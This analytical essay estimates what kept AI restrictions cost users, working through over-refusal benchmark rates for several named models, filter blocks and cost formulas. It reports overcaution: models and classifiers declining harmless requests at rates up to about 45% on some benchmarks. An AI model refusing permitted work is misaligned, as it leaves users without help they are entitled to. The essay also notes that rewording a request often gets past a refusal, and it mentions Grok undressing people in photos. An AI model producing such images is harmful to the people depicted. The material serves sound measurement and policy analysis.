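# Estimating what AI restrictions cost in usefulness when they were kept

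## Restrictions that lasted and the dispute over what they prove

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that regulate them, rule out some uses that customers want. For example, chatbots decline to write certain things, and chip makers need a licence to sell their fastest processors in some countries. Here, a restriction is any rule, technical block or access limit that stops people from using an AI system or AI chip in some way they want or would pay for. Its usefulness cost is the value those users lose compared with having the same product without the restriction. A kept restriction is one still substantially in force on the date of the estimate, which excludes a ban that stays on a company's website after the company has stopped enforcing it.

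Writers on AI disagree about whether restrictions can last when they make AI much less useful. Some hold that the demand for usefulness wears them all down. Others point to restrictions that are still in force, and the usual reply is that those restrictions reduce usefulness very little. Settling the dispute requires an estimate of how much usefulness the restrictions take away, based on something other than the fact that they lasted.

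The kept restrictions that people cite are of several kinds:

- Refusal rules, which developers train into a model so that it declines some requests. ChatGPT's refusal to write erotica is an example.
- Classifiers, which are separate models that screen each request or answer and block the ones that look dangerous, such as a request for help in making a pathogen.
- Limits on who gets access. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes a version of ChatGPT for users whom OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on violent, sexual and self-harm material than adults face.
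- Contract terms on use. These can be loose: according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, OpenAI lets the US Department of War use its system for all lawful purposes, subject to safety and oversight protocols. Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models are narrower.
- Export licences, through which a government decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, as the US government did with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

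OpenAI nearly dropped its rule against erotica. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for verified adults in October 2025, with a launch planned for the first quarter of 2026. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI then put the feature on indefinite hold after objections from inside the company and worries among investors. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and the old limits still applied, according to a Brazilian newspaper article, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

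### The claim that usefulness defeats every restriction

According to the argument, a restriction makes a product worse for some people, so customers move to a competitor that leaves it out. The company that kept the restriction would then have to drop it or lose the market. A government that imposed one would fall behind other countries until it gave way too.

Some people had proposed making AI safe by keeping it a "tool", a system that gives answers and leaves all action to people, as Google Maps proposes a route and the driver drives. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early and clear argument that tools would lose to "agents", which act by themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, dates the essay to 2016. Gwern has added to it since, but its core predates ChatGPT by six years.

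Part of the argument is about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions. Even if engineers made the software infinitely fast, the decisions would be only twice as fast. As the software improves, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing the overseer would speed up decisions by a larger factor.

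Gwern's other argument relies more on logic. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. So an agent that has learned when not to act should do at least as well as a tool everywhere, and better wherever acting helps.

That second argument extends to restrictions in general. A model without a refusal rule can do everything it could do with the rule, plus what the rule forbids. On this reasoning, a restriction can never make a product more useful to its buyer, but this doesn't hold for a buyer who wants the restriction. For example, a parent might set hours during which ChatGPT will coach a teenager through homework but won't write the essay. That parent is paying for the limit, so a competitor gains nothing with them by removing it.

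The essay has held up well on its own subject. AI companies now sell agents that write and run code and browse the web, and a rule that AI must only advise would seem outdated. But that is one restriction, and it limits usefulness unusually severely, so it is weak evidence about whether a rule against erotica will last.

Later writers have made the claim with varying strength. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, wanted humankind to hold off building human-level machines until their makers could show that they were reliably stable and obedient, but conceded that there would be strong incentives to "shove aside all restraint". *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that works towards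 automating the whole economy and invites readers to apply for jobs at the end of the essay. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their historical cases include the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which failed in the early nineteenth century because people smuggled out the designs. Both were export restrictions, so they are more relevant to AI chips than most of the examples in this debate, although a design or a program is far easier to smuggle than a shipment of processors.

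Grace (2022) counters in *Let's think about slowing down AI* with a list of technologies that she thinks are valuable but that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and large parts of medical research. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of uranium, which private companies may not enrich without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. Grace also suspects that pessimists notice some pressure to drop a restriction and treat it as unlimited, when in practice both the economic incentive to drop it and the forces holding it in place are limited. If she is right, the dispute is about how large each of them is.

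### The reply that they were cheap all along

Barnett and his co-authors, who defend the claim, answer such lists by saying that nuclear energy was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at nearly the same price. Human cloning, they say, would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. They argue that human control is tested by technologies with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built. The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* says more bluntly that an unwanted technology is often just that, unwanted. Even Grace partly concedes the point about one of her own examples, adding that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may simply not be useful.

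The same reply applies to the erotica rule. In remarks that Tom's Guide quotes from Axios, a spokesperson said OpenAI had delayed adult mode to concentrate on work that mattered more to more users. That seems to imply that the restriction made ChatGPT only slightly less useful. Thubron's account allows another reading. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok has a "Spicy" mode, had just faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions after users made Grok undress people in photographs, some of them minors. Perhaps many ChatGPT users badly wanted erotica, and OpenAI judged the legal danger to be worse than the lost business. The restriction would then have made ChatGPT much less useful, even though OpenAI kept it. Both readings predict that OpenAI would keep the rule, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that it did.

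This is where the reply can become circular. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a direct response to the Mechanize essay, calls its position unfalsifiable, because its authors judge how useful a technology was by looking at whether and when people developed it. Applied to restrictions, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Every costly restriction falls.
2. This restriction has not fallen.
3. Therefore this restriction was not costly.

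The inference is valid, but step 1 is the claim in dispute. Anyone who uses that step to sort the cases ensures that no case can count against it.

Suppose a restriction is equally likely to reduce usefulness a lot or a little, and that 20% of restrictions that reduce it a lot last, compared with 80% of those that reduce it a little (invented figures). Learning that this restriction lasted should lower our probability that it reduces usefulness a lot from 50% to 20%, since (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. Survival is therefore some evidence that a restriction reduces usefulness only a little. But the 20% survival rate has to come from other restrictions whose effect on usefulness was established by other means. Anyone who believes step 1 assumes that this rate is zero. The probability that any surviving restriction reduced usefulness a lot is then also zero, whatever the starting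 odds, and no number of examples can change it.

Drago's charge is a little too broad for the essay he is answering. Anyone can check reasons like "there were good substitutes" and "the payoff comes too slowly" without asking whether the restriction lasted. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, in a summary of case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger, reports that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. So substitutes for nuclear power existed, but they were not quite as good. People can fairly disagree about whether tens of billions a year is "cheap" for a country of that size, but the disagreement is at least about a number.

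The check is harder for cloning. One approach is to ask what people thought cloning was worth before anyone knew that the restraint would hold. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly presented human cloning as the future, and a good one. This is evidence against the claim that cloning never tempted anybody, but it isn't much of a measurement. The essay Karpf quotes, by Microsoft's Nathan Myhrvold, makes a moral case for permitting cloning by comparing the fear of clones to racism, and it doesn't estimate what cloning would earn.

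A second way to protect the claim from evidence is to leave its timing open. If a restriction has lasted ten years, its critics can say that it will fall in twenty. Barnett and his co-authors allow that bans delay things, and Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents while insisting that "the pressure will always be there". Both statements may be true, but they can't be tested until somebody attaches a date to them.

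### Large figures and loud complaints

The size of a problem does not prove that restricting work on it did great harm, and people who cite lasting restrictions are mistaken when they treat it as proof. For example, Grace writes in her list that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. The harm done by the ban is the number of those deaths that a vaccine would have prevented, which depends on whether the trials would have produced one that worked, how soon, and how many people would have received it. That number could still be enormous, but 500,000 a year is only its upper limit.

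Even a correct estimate of the benefit given up may not show how hard a restriction was to keep. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the climate, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Most of that benefit would go to the world at large, and no company or ministry could collect it, so restraint may have been easier than the figures suggest. Across its three cases (the third is medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers), AI Impacts could not determine whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. In its summary, it gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

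Estimates of lost usefulness should therefore be paired with a measure of commercial pressure, meaning the part of the loss that falls on whoever can lift the restriction. Users may lose a great deal from a rule while the company that wrote it loses almost nothing, so it is not surprising when such a rule lasts. The gap is wider still with export licences, because the chip maker loses the sale but a government decides whether to lift the restriction.

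Complaints should be interpreted with the same care. Tom's Guide mentions adults who protested when OpenAI's age-prediction system took them for teenagers and applied stricter limits. Their complaints show that the restriction affects people it was not meant for, but not how many, how much they would have paid to have it removed, or whether any of them left. People who would have liked a feature but never expected it mostly don't complain, so a restriction can reduce usefulness a lot while drawing few complaints.

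### Every costly restriction, or most of them

The claim about usefulness can be universal, that every restriction that makes AI less useful is eventually dropped, or statistical, that most are. A single such restriction that lasted would refute the universal version but not the statistical one.

One counterexample is enough to refute the universal version of the claim if it meets four conditions. The restriction must still be in force in substance. It must have greatly reduced usefulness, according to evidence that somebody could have gathered without knowing whether the restriction lasted. Enough time must have passed for pressure to lift it to take effect. Some of the loss must also have fallen on the people who could have lifted it, since otherwise they had no pressure to resist. A defender of the claim may fairly insist on all four conditions, as long as they are fixed before anyone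 looks at the case.

A defender cannot fairly narrow the claim and then keep using it as though it were broad. Drago criticizes Barnett and his co-authors for doing something like this. They begin with technology in general and end with technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The narrower claim is easier to believe, but it no longer covers most restrictions on AI. Nobody thinks, for example, that a chatbot that writes erotica gives its owner an overwhelming advantage over rivals. The narrower claim therefore gives no reason to expect that a given refusal rule will be dropped.

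Gwern's position is closer to the statistical version of the claim, that buyers will "systematically" prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, though regulation may sometimes win. A single restriction that lasted doesn't refute this. Testing it requires counting the restrictions that made AI much less useful and were dropped, as well as those that lasted. Ten such restrictions still in force could be ten out of fifteen, which would mean that most last, or ten out of two hundred, which would mean that 95% were dropped and would strongly support the claim. Surveys of restraint tend to collect only the ten that lasted, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

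The count should also include restrictions that barely reduce usefulness. Companies drop rules for many reasons, including a change of management or a product redesign. If they drop 70% of the restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness and 70% of those that barely reduce it, then lost usefulness does not explain why the restrictions were dropped.

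## Defining the cost before measuring it

Economists measure a rule's cost by what people give up because of it, which they call opportunity cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) illustrates this in its guidelines for economic analysis with a drive to the store, which costs the price of the gas plus the value of the driver's time. Similarly, if a chatbot declines to give a nurse a drug dose and she spends ten minutes looking it up, those ten minutes are part of the restriction's cost, although no money changes hands.

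AI researchers have a narrower term, the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", for what a developer gives up to make a model safe. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, from the early days of ChatGPT, divides it into lost performance, the expense of the safety work and the delay before launch. He suggests measuring lost performance in computing power. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, the tax is 100%. This works when safety training has made the answers slightly worse, but not for refusals, because more computing power won't get the user a declined answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training models with AI-related text, counts both how complicated a safety technique is to implement and how much general ability the model loses as part of the tax. The finished model could decline a harmless request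 without affecting either.

### Whose loss counts

EPA's analysts begin by settling who has "standing", meaning whose gains and losses they will count. A restriction on AI affects users, who lose answers or products they wanted, and the developer or chip maker, which loses sales and pays to run the restriction. Society's loss is smaller than the sum of these losses because some of them are gains for someone else. If a customer cancels a $20 subscription and buys a rival's for $20, one company loses what the other gains, and EPA warns against confusing such transfers with costs.

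The usefulness cost of a restriction is the loss to users, including users abroad. The EPA usually counts only benefits to people inside the country. That may suit a national regulator, but for an export licence it would leave out most of the users' loss, since the buyers who go without chips are foreign.

Commercial pressure, meaning what the restriction costs whoever could lift it, should be measured separately. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) show how far apart the interests of users and companies can be. They asked 1,908 American users of AI whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this gives $172 billion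 a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The main AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion in 2025.

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that AI produced $97 billion in consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue. Users therefore got 12 to 14 times as much as the companies did. The surplus has since grown to $183 billion for July 2026, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. The surveys were hypothetical, and people may price a month without AI differently when they actually have to live through one.

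A restriction's cost to users doesn't determine its cost to the company. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 to her, and a new refusal rule reduces its worth to $70. She is $30 worse off, but she still gets $50 more than she pays, so she stays and the company loses nothing. Now suppose a rival sells an equally good chatbot without the rule for $20. She spends an afternoon switching, and the company loses $20 a month.

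Competition therefore moves the loss from users to the company. Users can lose a lot from a rule when they have no good substitute, yet the company that wrote it faces almost no pressure. When there are many substitutes, users lose little because they can switch, which puts the company under great pressure. This is a problem for the claim that the demand for usefulness defeats every restriction, since market pressure may be strongest where users' net loss is smallest. AI chatbots seem to be fairly close substitutes for one another. The users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had 2.6 different tools on average, and those with more tools didn't value AI significantly more, which the researchers read as a possible sign that one tool can replace another.

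### Compared with what, and for how long

Estimating what users lose to a restriction requires a baseline to compare against. EPA's baseline for a regulation is its best assessment of how the world would develop without that regulation, and the agency asks analysts to choose a likely outcome instead of an extreme one. For OpenAI's rule against erotica, one baseline is ChatGPT with that rule deleted and everything else the same. Another is the "adult mode" that OpenAI planned, which would still have excluded anyone who didn't want to verify their age. Users lose less when the rule is compared with the second baseline, because some of them would have gone without erotica anyway.

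Testing overlapping restrictions one at a time can hide their cost. Suppose a classifier blocks 50,000 harmless requests a day, and the model behind it would have refused all of them too. Removing only the classifier or only the model's refusal training would still leave these requests unanswered, so an analyst who tests each separately will conclude that neither reduces usefulness, even though together they deprive users of 50,000 answers a day. Estimating the cost of the pair as well as the cost of each avoids this error.

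Whittington, an economist commenting on US government guidance, argues that analysts should routinely use several baselines, partly because an analyst with only one can choose it strategically. Even an honest analyst may struggle to establish a baseline for a restriction that has been in force for years. The EPA suggests comparing regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, but adds that it is hard to separate a rule's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. For an AI restriction, rival chatbots without it can serve as the comparison, provided they don't also differ in price or quality.

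The period an estimate covers matters because some costs come once and others every day. Leike's rough guess was that making InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, added 5% to 20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. That money is spent whether or not the company later loosens its rules, so it gives the company no reason to loosen them. EPA also leaves out such "sunk" costs. The relevant cost of a kept restriction is the cost of keeping it for another year. Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve may understate that cost, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a whole year. Each estimate also needs a date, since the cost can change while the rule stays the same.

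### The price of loosening a rule slightly

A developer can loosen a restriction without lifting it, for example by raising the estimated likelihood of danger at which a classifier blocks a request from 80% to 90%. A limit's shadow price is the gain from loosening it by one unit. For a factory short of steel, it is what the owner would pay for one more tonne, according to the interpretation Queen Mary University of London teaches its mathematics students.

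A lecture from Brown University's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) has a worked problem that carries over well. The aim is to make 3x₁ + 5x₂ as large as possible, which we can think of as a company's earnings from two goods, subject to three limits:

- x₁ ≤ 4
- 2x₂ ≤ 12
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 18

The best plan is to make 2 of the first good and 6 of the second, which earns 36. Raising the limit on the first good from 4 to 5 gains nothing, because the best plan makes only 2, so that limit has a shadow price of zero. A rule against something nobody asks a chatbot to do is similar. Raising the limit of 12 to 13 increases earnings to 37.5, so that limit has a shadow price of 1.5.

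A restriction with a low shadow price can still reduce earnings a lot. If the company scrapped the limit 2x₂ ≤ 12, it could make 9 of the second good and none of the first, and earn 45. The limit therefore costs the company 9, a quarter of its present earnings, although loosening the limit by one unit would gain only 1.5. Similarly, evidence that users barely noticed a small change to a filter doesn't show that the whole filter has little effect on usefulness.

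Some AI training methods have a shadow price built in. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes one, Safe-RLHF, which trains a model to maximize its helpfulness score while keeping its harmfulness score below a limit. A number called a Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. At the best solution, that number is the shadow price of the harm limit, meaning the helpfulness the model would gain if developers allowed slightly more harm. But this gain is measured in points from a scoring model, and there is no standard way to convert those to dollars.

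How people get around a rule can also show how much it burdens them. US fuel-economy standards gave carmakers extra credit for cars with flexible-fuel capacity. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, reasoned that carmakers would use this loophole until it cost them as much as actually improving fuel economy, so the observable cost of the loophole could be used to estimate the hidden cost of improvement. They estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost $9 to $27 per vehicle. Chatbot users can similarly get around a refusal by rewording their request. Someone who knows that rewording takes 30 seconds and reliably works loses at most about 30 seconds to a refusal, however valuable the answer is. The loss may be much larger for users who don't know this, or when rewording can't get past the rule.

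### Gross cost, net cost and the formula

Gross cost is what users lose before anyone looks for another way to get the same thing. Net cost is what remains afterwards:

**net cost = affected uses × value per use × share not recovered elsewhere + cost of running the restriction**

Affected uses are those the restriction prevented, including questions people didn't ask because they expected a refusal. Value per use is how much more the answer would have been worth to the user than its price. Rewording a request takes time, so a user who succeeds on the second attempt still loses a little of the value.

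The last term includes the computing power for a classifier and the salaries of people who handle appeals. EPA calls such spending compliance cost and separates it from the value of goods that a rule stops people from producing and from losses in product quality. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because a filter that costs almost nothing to run can still block many useful answers.

An analyst can easily subtract the same recovery twice. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* describes a similar mistake by managers. A shadow price already allows for some costs, so a manager who treats it as the most to pay for an extra unit can decide wrongly. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, respondents priced the loss of every AI tool at once, so their answers should already allow for falling back on a search engine or a library, but not for switching from ChatGPT to Claude.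 An analyst who starts with those survey figures should subtract only what users recover through other AI tools.

Safety benefits and commercial gains belong on separate lines from the cost to users. Suppose a filter costs users $3 million a year, prevents $10 million of harm and wins the company $5 million in contracts from cautious customers. The filter is a good idea and the company has good reason to keep it, but it still costs users $3 million. Subtracting the benefits would make every worthwhile restriction appear to have no cost, so we couldn't tell whether people ever keep restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness.

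### An invented chatbot

In an invented example, a chatbot earns $500 million in yearly revenue and receives 10 million requests a day. Its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 50,000 a day. Users recover 60% of those by rephrasing or using another tool, and lose $0.40 on each of the remaining 20,000. If the filter costs nothing to run, the net cost is $8,000 a day, or $2.92 million a year, which is about 0.6% of revenue. The gross cost, which counts all 50,000 blocked requests, is $7.3 million a year, or about 1.5% of revenue. These percentages compare users' losses with the company's revenue and don't measure lost sales.

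The $0.40 is roughly what the survey implies for someone who sends 300 requests a month. Users wanted a mean of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, or about $0.42 per request. The median user wanted only about $11.50, or about $0.04 per request. The mean is the right figure for adding up losses across all users, as long as the filter blocks everybody's requests at the same rate. If it mostly blocks professionals with urgent questions, $4 per request might be closer.

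The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range | Net cost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly blocked | 0.2% to 1% | $1.17 million to $5.84 million | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Share recovered | 80% down to 40% | $1.46 million to $4.38 million | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Value lost per unrecovered request | $0.04 to $4 | $0.29 million to $29.2 million | 0.06% to 5.8% |
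| Running cost per request | $0 to $0.001 | $2.92 million to $6.57 million | 0.6% to 1.3% |

The estimate depends most on the value of a request, because its plausible range spans a factor of 100, while the blocking rate varies by a factor of five and the unrecovered share by a factor of three. A precise measurement of the blocking rate would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. Raising the recovered share from 60% to 80% halves the loss, because the unrecovered share falls from 40% to 20%. Running costs can also be large, because the company pays them on all 10 million requests. At $0.0008 a request, the filter would cost as much to run as the users lose.

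The result also depends on the total against which the loss is measured. At $0.40 each, all the chatbot's requests are worth $1.46 billion a year to users, and the $2.92 million loss is 0.2% of that. This share would be the same at $0.04 or $4 per request, provided the blocked requests are worth as much as the others, so it is useful when nobody knows what a request is worth. An average over all users can still hide a heavy loss to a few. If all 50,000 requests wrongly blocked each day came from 10,000 pharmacists who send ten a day each, the filter would block half of the pharmacists' requests, and a fifth of all their requests would never be recovered.

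### When to call a restriction costly

Anyone who decides what counts as costly after seeing the estimate can get either answer, so the threshold has to come first. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would leave for cheaper rivals. The threshold should be well below that if it is to catch restrictions under real pressure. Here it is 1% of the restricted product's yearly revenue, which is a round number with no deeper justification. The verdicts are:

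- **Costly**, if the lower bound of the estimate is above the threshold.
- **Cheap**, if the upper bound is below the threshold.
- **Undetermined**, in every other case.
- **Costly then cheap**, if the restriction was costly at an earlier date and is cheap at a later one, by the same threshold.
- **Cheap then costly**, if it changed in the other direction.

We judge the users' loss and the company's loss separately, because a restriction that causes a loss only for users can't refute the claim that usefulness always prevails over restrictions.

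If the value of a request is the only uncertain input, the invented chatbot's filter costs between 0.06% and 5.8% of revenue, so we can't tell whether it is cheap. With a threshold of 10%, the same filter would count as cheap. An analyst could therefore make it look harmless just by raising the threshold.

EPA tells its analysts to use the most defensible central estimate of compliance costs and warns that using an upper bound instead would bias the result. That is good advice for an agency that has to decide whether to issue a rule. Someone who surveys old restrictions can leave a case open, and relying on a central estimate of 0.6% would mean classifying this filter's effect on usefulness as small when the true figure might be ten times as high. This caution will leave many cases undetermined, and neither side of the dispute can then count them as evidence for its position.

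Sources that disagree often measure different things, so the analyst should work out which gives a lower bound and which an upper bound. For the same chatbot, with a request now valued at $0.40, suppose that users who complained lost the equivalent of 0.1% of revenue. That is a lower bound, because other users lost something without complaining. The gross cost of 1.5% is an upper bound on users' net loss, because it assumes that nobody recovered anything. There is no evidence about how many users recovered to support averaging the two bounds to 0.8%, a figure that would make the filter cheap. The bounds alone don't settle whether the filter is cheap, but they do show what to measure next. If a study found that users recover at least half of the blocked requests, the upper bound would fall to 0.73% and the filter would be cheap.

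Some figures that look like bounds aren't. The $172 billion surplus isn't an upper bound on what restrictions could take from American consumers, because the people surveyed were valuing AI tools with their existing restrictions, so the total leaves out any use that no tool allows. A chip maker's write-down of stock it can't sell as planned doesn't measure what the buyers lost, either. If one source's lower bound is higher than another's upper bound, at least one of them isn't a bound on the quantity in question, and the first thing to check is whether both sources used the same baseline.

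## What over-refusal rates measure

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers measure how often this happens with over-refusal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They often treat the resulting rate as a sign of how useful a model still is. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used two such benchmarks to check that training a model to resist misuse hadn't made it less useful. But the rate helps estimate only one input to the formula for net cost, the number of affected uses, and it needs a lot of adjustment first.

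### How researchers build and score a benchmark

XSTest (2023), OR-Bench (2024) and FalseReject (2025) each collect prompts that look unsafe but are safe to answer. One OR-Bench prompt asks for advice on writing a story that may resemble a deception. In all three, a tester sends each prompt to the model in a new conversation, and a judge labels the answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declined.

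The cheapest way to identify refusals is string matching, in which a program searches answers for stock phrases. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or something similar. This method also counts replies in which a model says it cannot rate a sentence without more context, which is arguably reasonable.

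*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the most recent large set of rates. The paper is mainly about whether a model that has just refused a large request will grant a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models. Two AI models from rival companies labelled each answer "complied", "partial", "refused" or "clarify", and an answer counted as a refusal only if both chose "refused". An offer to do a different task was a refusal. Telling a user that no amount of lemon juice cures cancer was compliance, because the user had asked for information and received it.

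Jordan also ran string matching on the same answers, which overstated one model's refusal rate and understated another's. It gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, a rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to decline in a conversational way that a list of phrases doesn't catch. By string matching, GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Opus 5, but by the judges' count it refused less than twice as often. These aren't over-refusal rates, because some of the prompts were harmful.

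AI judges make mistakes too. One author labelled 100 answers by hand, mostly of the kinds that judges were likely to get wrong. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and the author agreed with the judges on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the response a refusal or a watered-down answer, while the author labelled it an answer, so Jordan's rates may be slightly too high.

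### Rates in August 2026

The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model declined in its own words. For Opus 5, a separate row gives the percentage that Anthropic's filter stopped. OR-Bench-Hard is the difficult part of OR-Bench.

| | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 250 | 1,319 | 1,187 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, filter blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
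| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

We can no longer learn much about models like these from XSTest. A rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250, and the worst model in the table declined seven. On FalseReject, the same models declined between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts. Someone could cite Opus 5's total of 1.6% on XSTest to show that it hardly ever over-refuses, or its 28.7% on FalseReject to show the opposite. Both numbers are correct, but Opus 5 has no single over-refusal rate, because the rate depends on the prompts at least as much as on the model.

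Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found the same dependence in 16 older open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers asked the models to answer in the role of people of various races, religions and genders. The models declined an average of 1.37% of the time when asked to say whether one sentence followed from another, and 14.68% when asked to rate how offensive a sentence was.

Users can't expect to recover much by repeating a refused prompt, because models usually refuse it again. Jordan took the harmless or merely controversial prompts that each model had declined and sent them four more times. Opus 5 sometimes answered and sometimes declined in only 30 of 297 cases, about 10%, and the other models ranged from 1.9% to 15%. (These shares depend heavily on how one treats answers that the judges disagreed about, and under the loosest rule they rise to between 22% and 34.5%.)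 Changing the request works far better. Jordan had 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the rewritten versions every time. But a user who needed code and got an explanation has recovered only part of the code's value.

### Filters and the model's own refusals

A provider's filter can stop a request before or while the model answers it, the model can write a refusal, or another filter can hold back the finished answer. A single over-refusal rate combines all three, which makes it hard to tell how much any one restriction reduces usefulness.

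On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter in front of Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model declined another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. If Anthropic kept the filter and trained the model never to refuse, users would get answers to at most another 6.2% of the prompts. If it removed the filter and left the model alone, they would get answers to at most another 17.4%, and probably less, because the model would decline some of the prompts the filter now blocks. Opus 5 declined about 7.5% of the prompts that got past the filter. At that rate, it would decline 1.3 percentage points' worth of the blocked prompts and answer the other 16.1. The true figure is probably lower, since the filter presumably catches the prompts that look most dangerous. Attributing all 23.6% to the filter would overstate how much it reduces usefulness.

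Across all 7,664 prompts, filters stopped 794 requests to Opus 5 and 146 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but none to Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. A comparison of written refusals alone therefore favours companies that rely on filters. By that measure, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard. With filter blocks included, it had the third highest. This probably explains how Anthropic could report in the July 2026 system card for Opus 5 that the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

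A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. When a filter stops a message to Opus 5, the user can edit it and try again or send it to a less capable model, and some users have set Claude to switch models automatically, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users who switch lose only the difference between the two models' answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of that difference for Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model than Opus 5 with stricter filters. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5.2-point gap is not a clean measure of the diversion's effect.

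### From a benchmark to real traffic

Benchmark prompts are rare in real use, and a benchmark rate has to be scaled down accordingly:

**traffic rate = share of requests like the benchmark's × benchmark rate + share of other requests × their refusal rate**

If 0.1% of the requests people send to Opus 5 resemble the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a refusal rate of 23.6% on the benchmark becomes 0.0236% of traffic, or about one request in 4,200. The hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day would then wrongly decline 2,360 of them, instead of the 50,000 assumed earlier. This result depends on the 0.1% share, which is an assumption. If the share were 1%, the chatbot would wrongly decline 23,600 requests a day.

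The second term is easy to forget because the chatbot seldom refuses ordinary requests, but it can be large because there are so many of them. If the chatbot wrongly refused 0.01% of them, that would add almost 1,000 refusals a day, or more than 40% on top of the 2,360. A benchmark made up only of alarming prompts can't measure these refusals.

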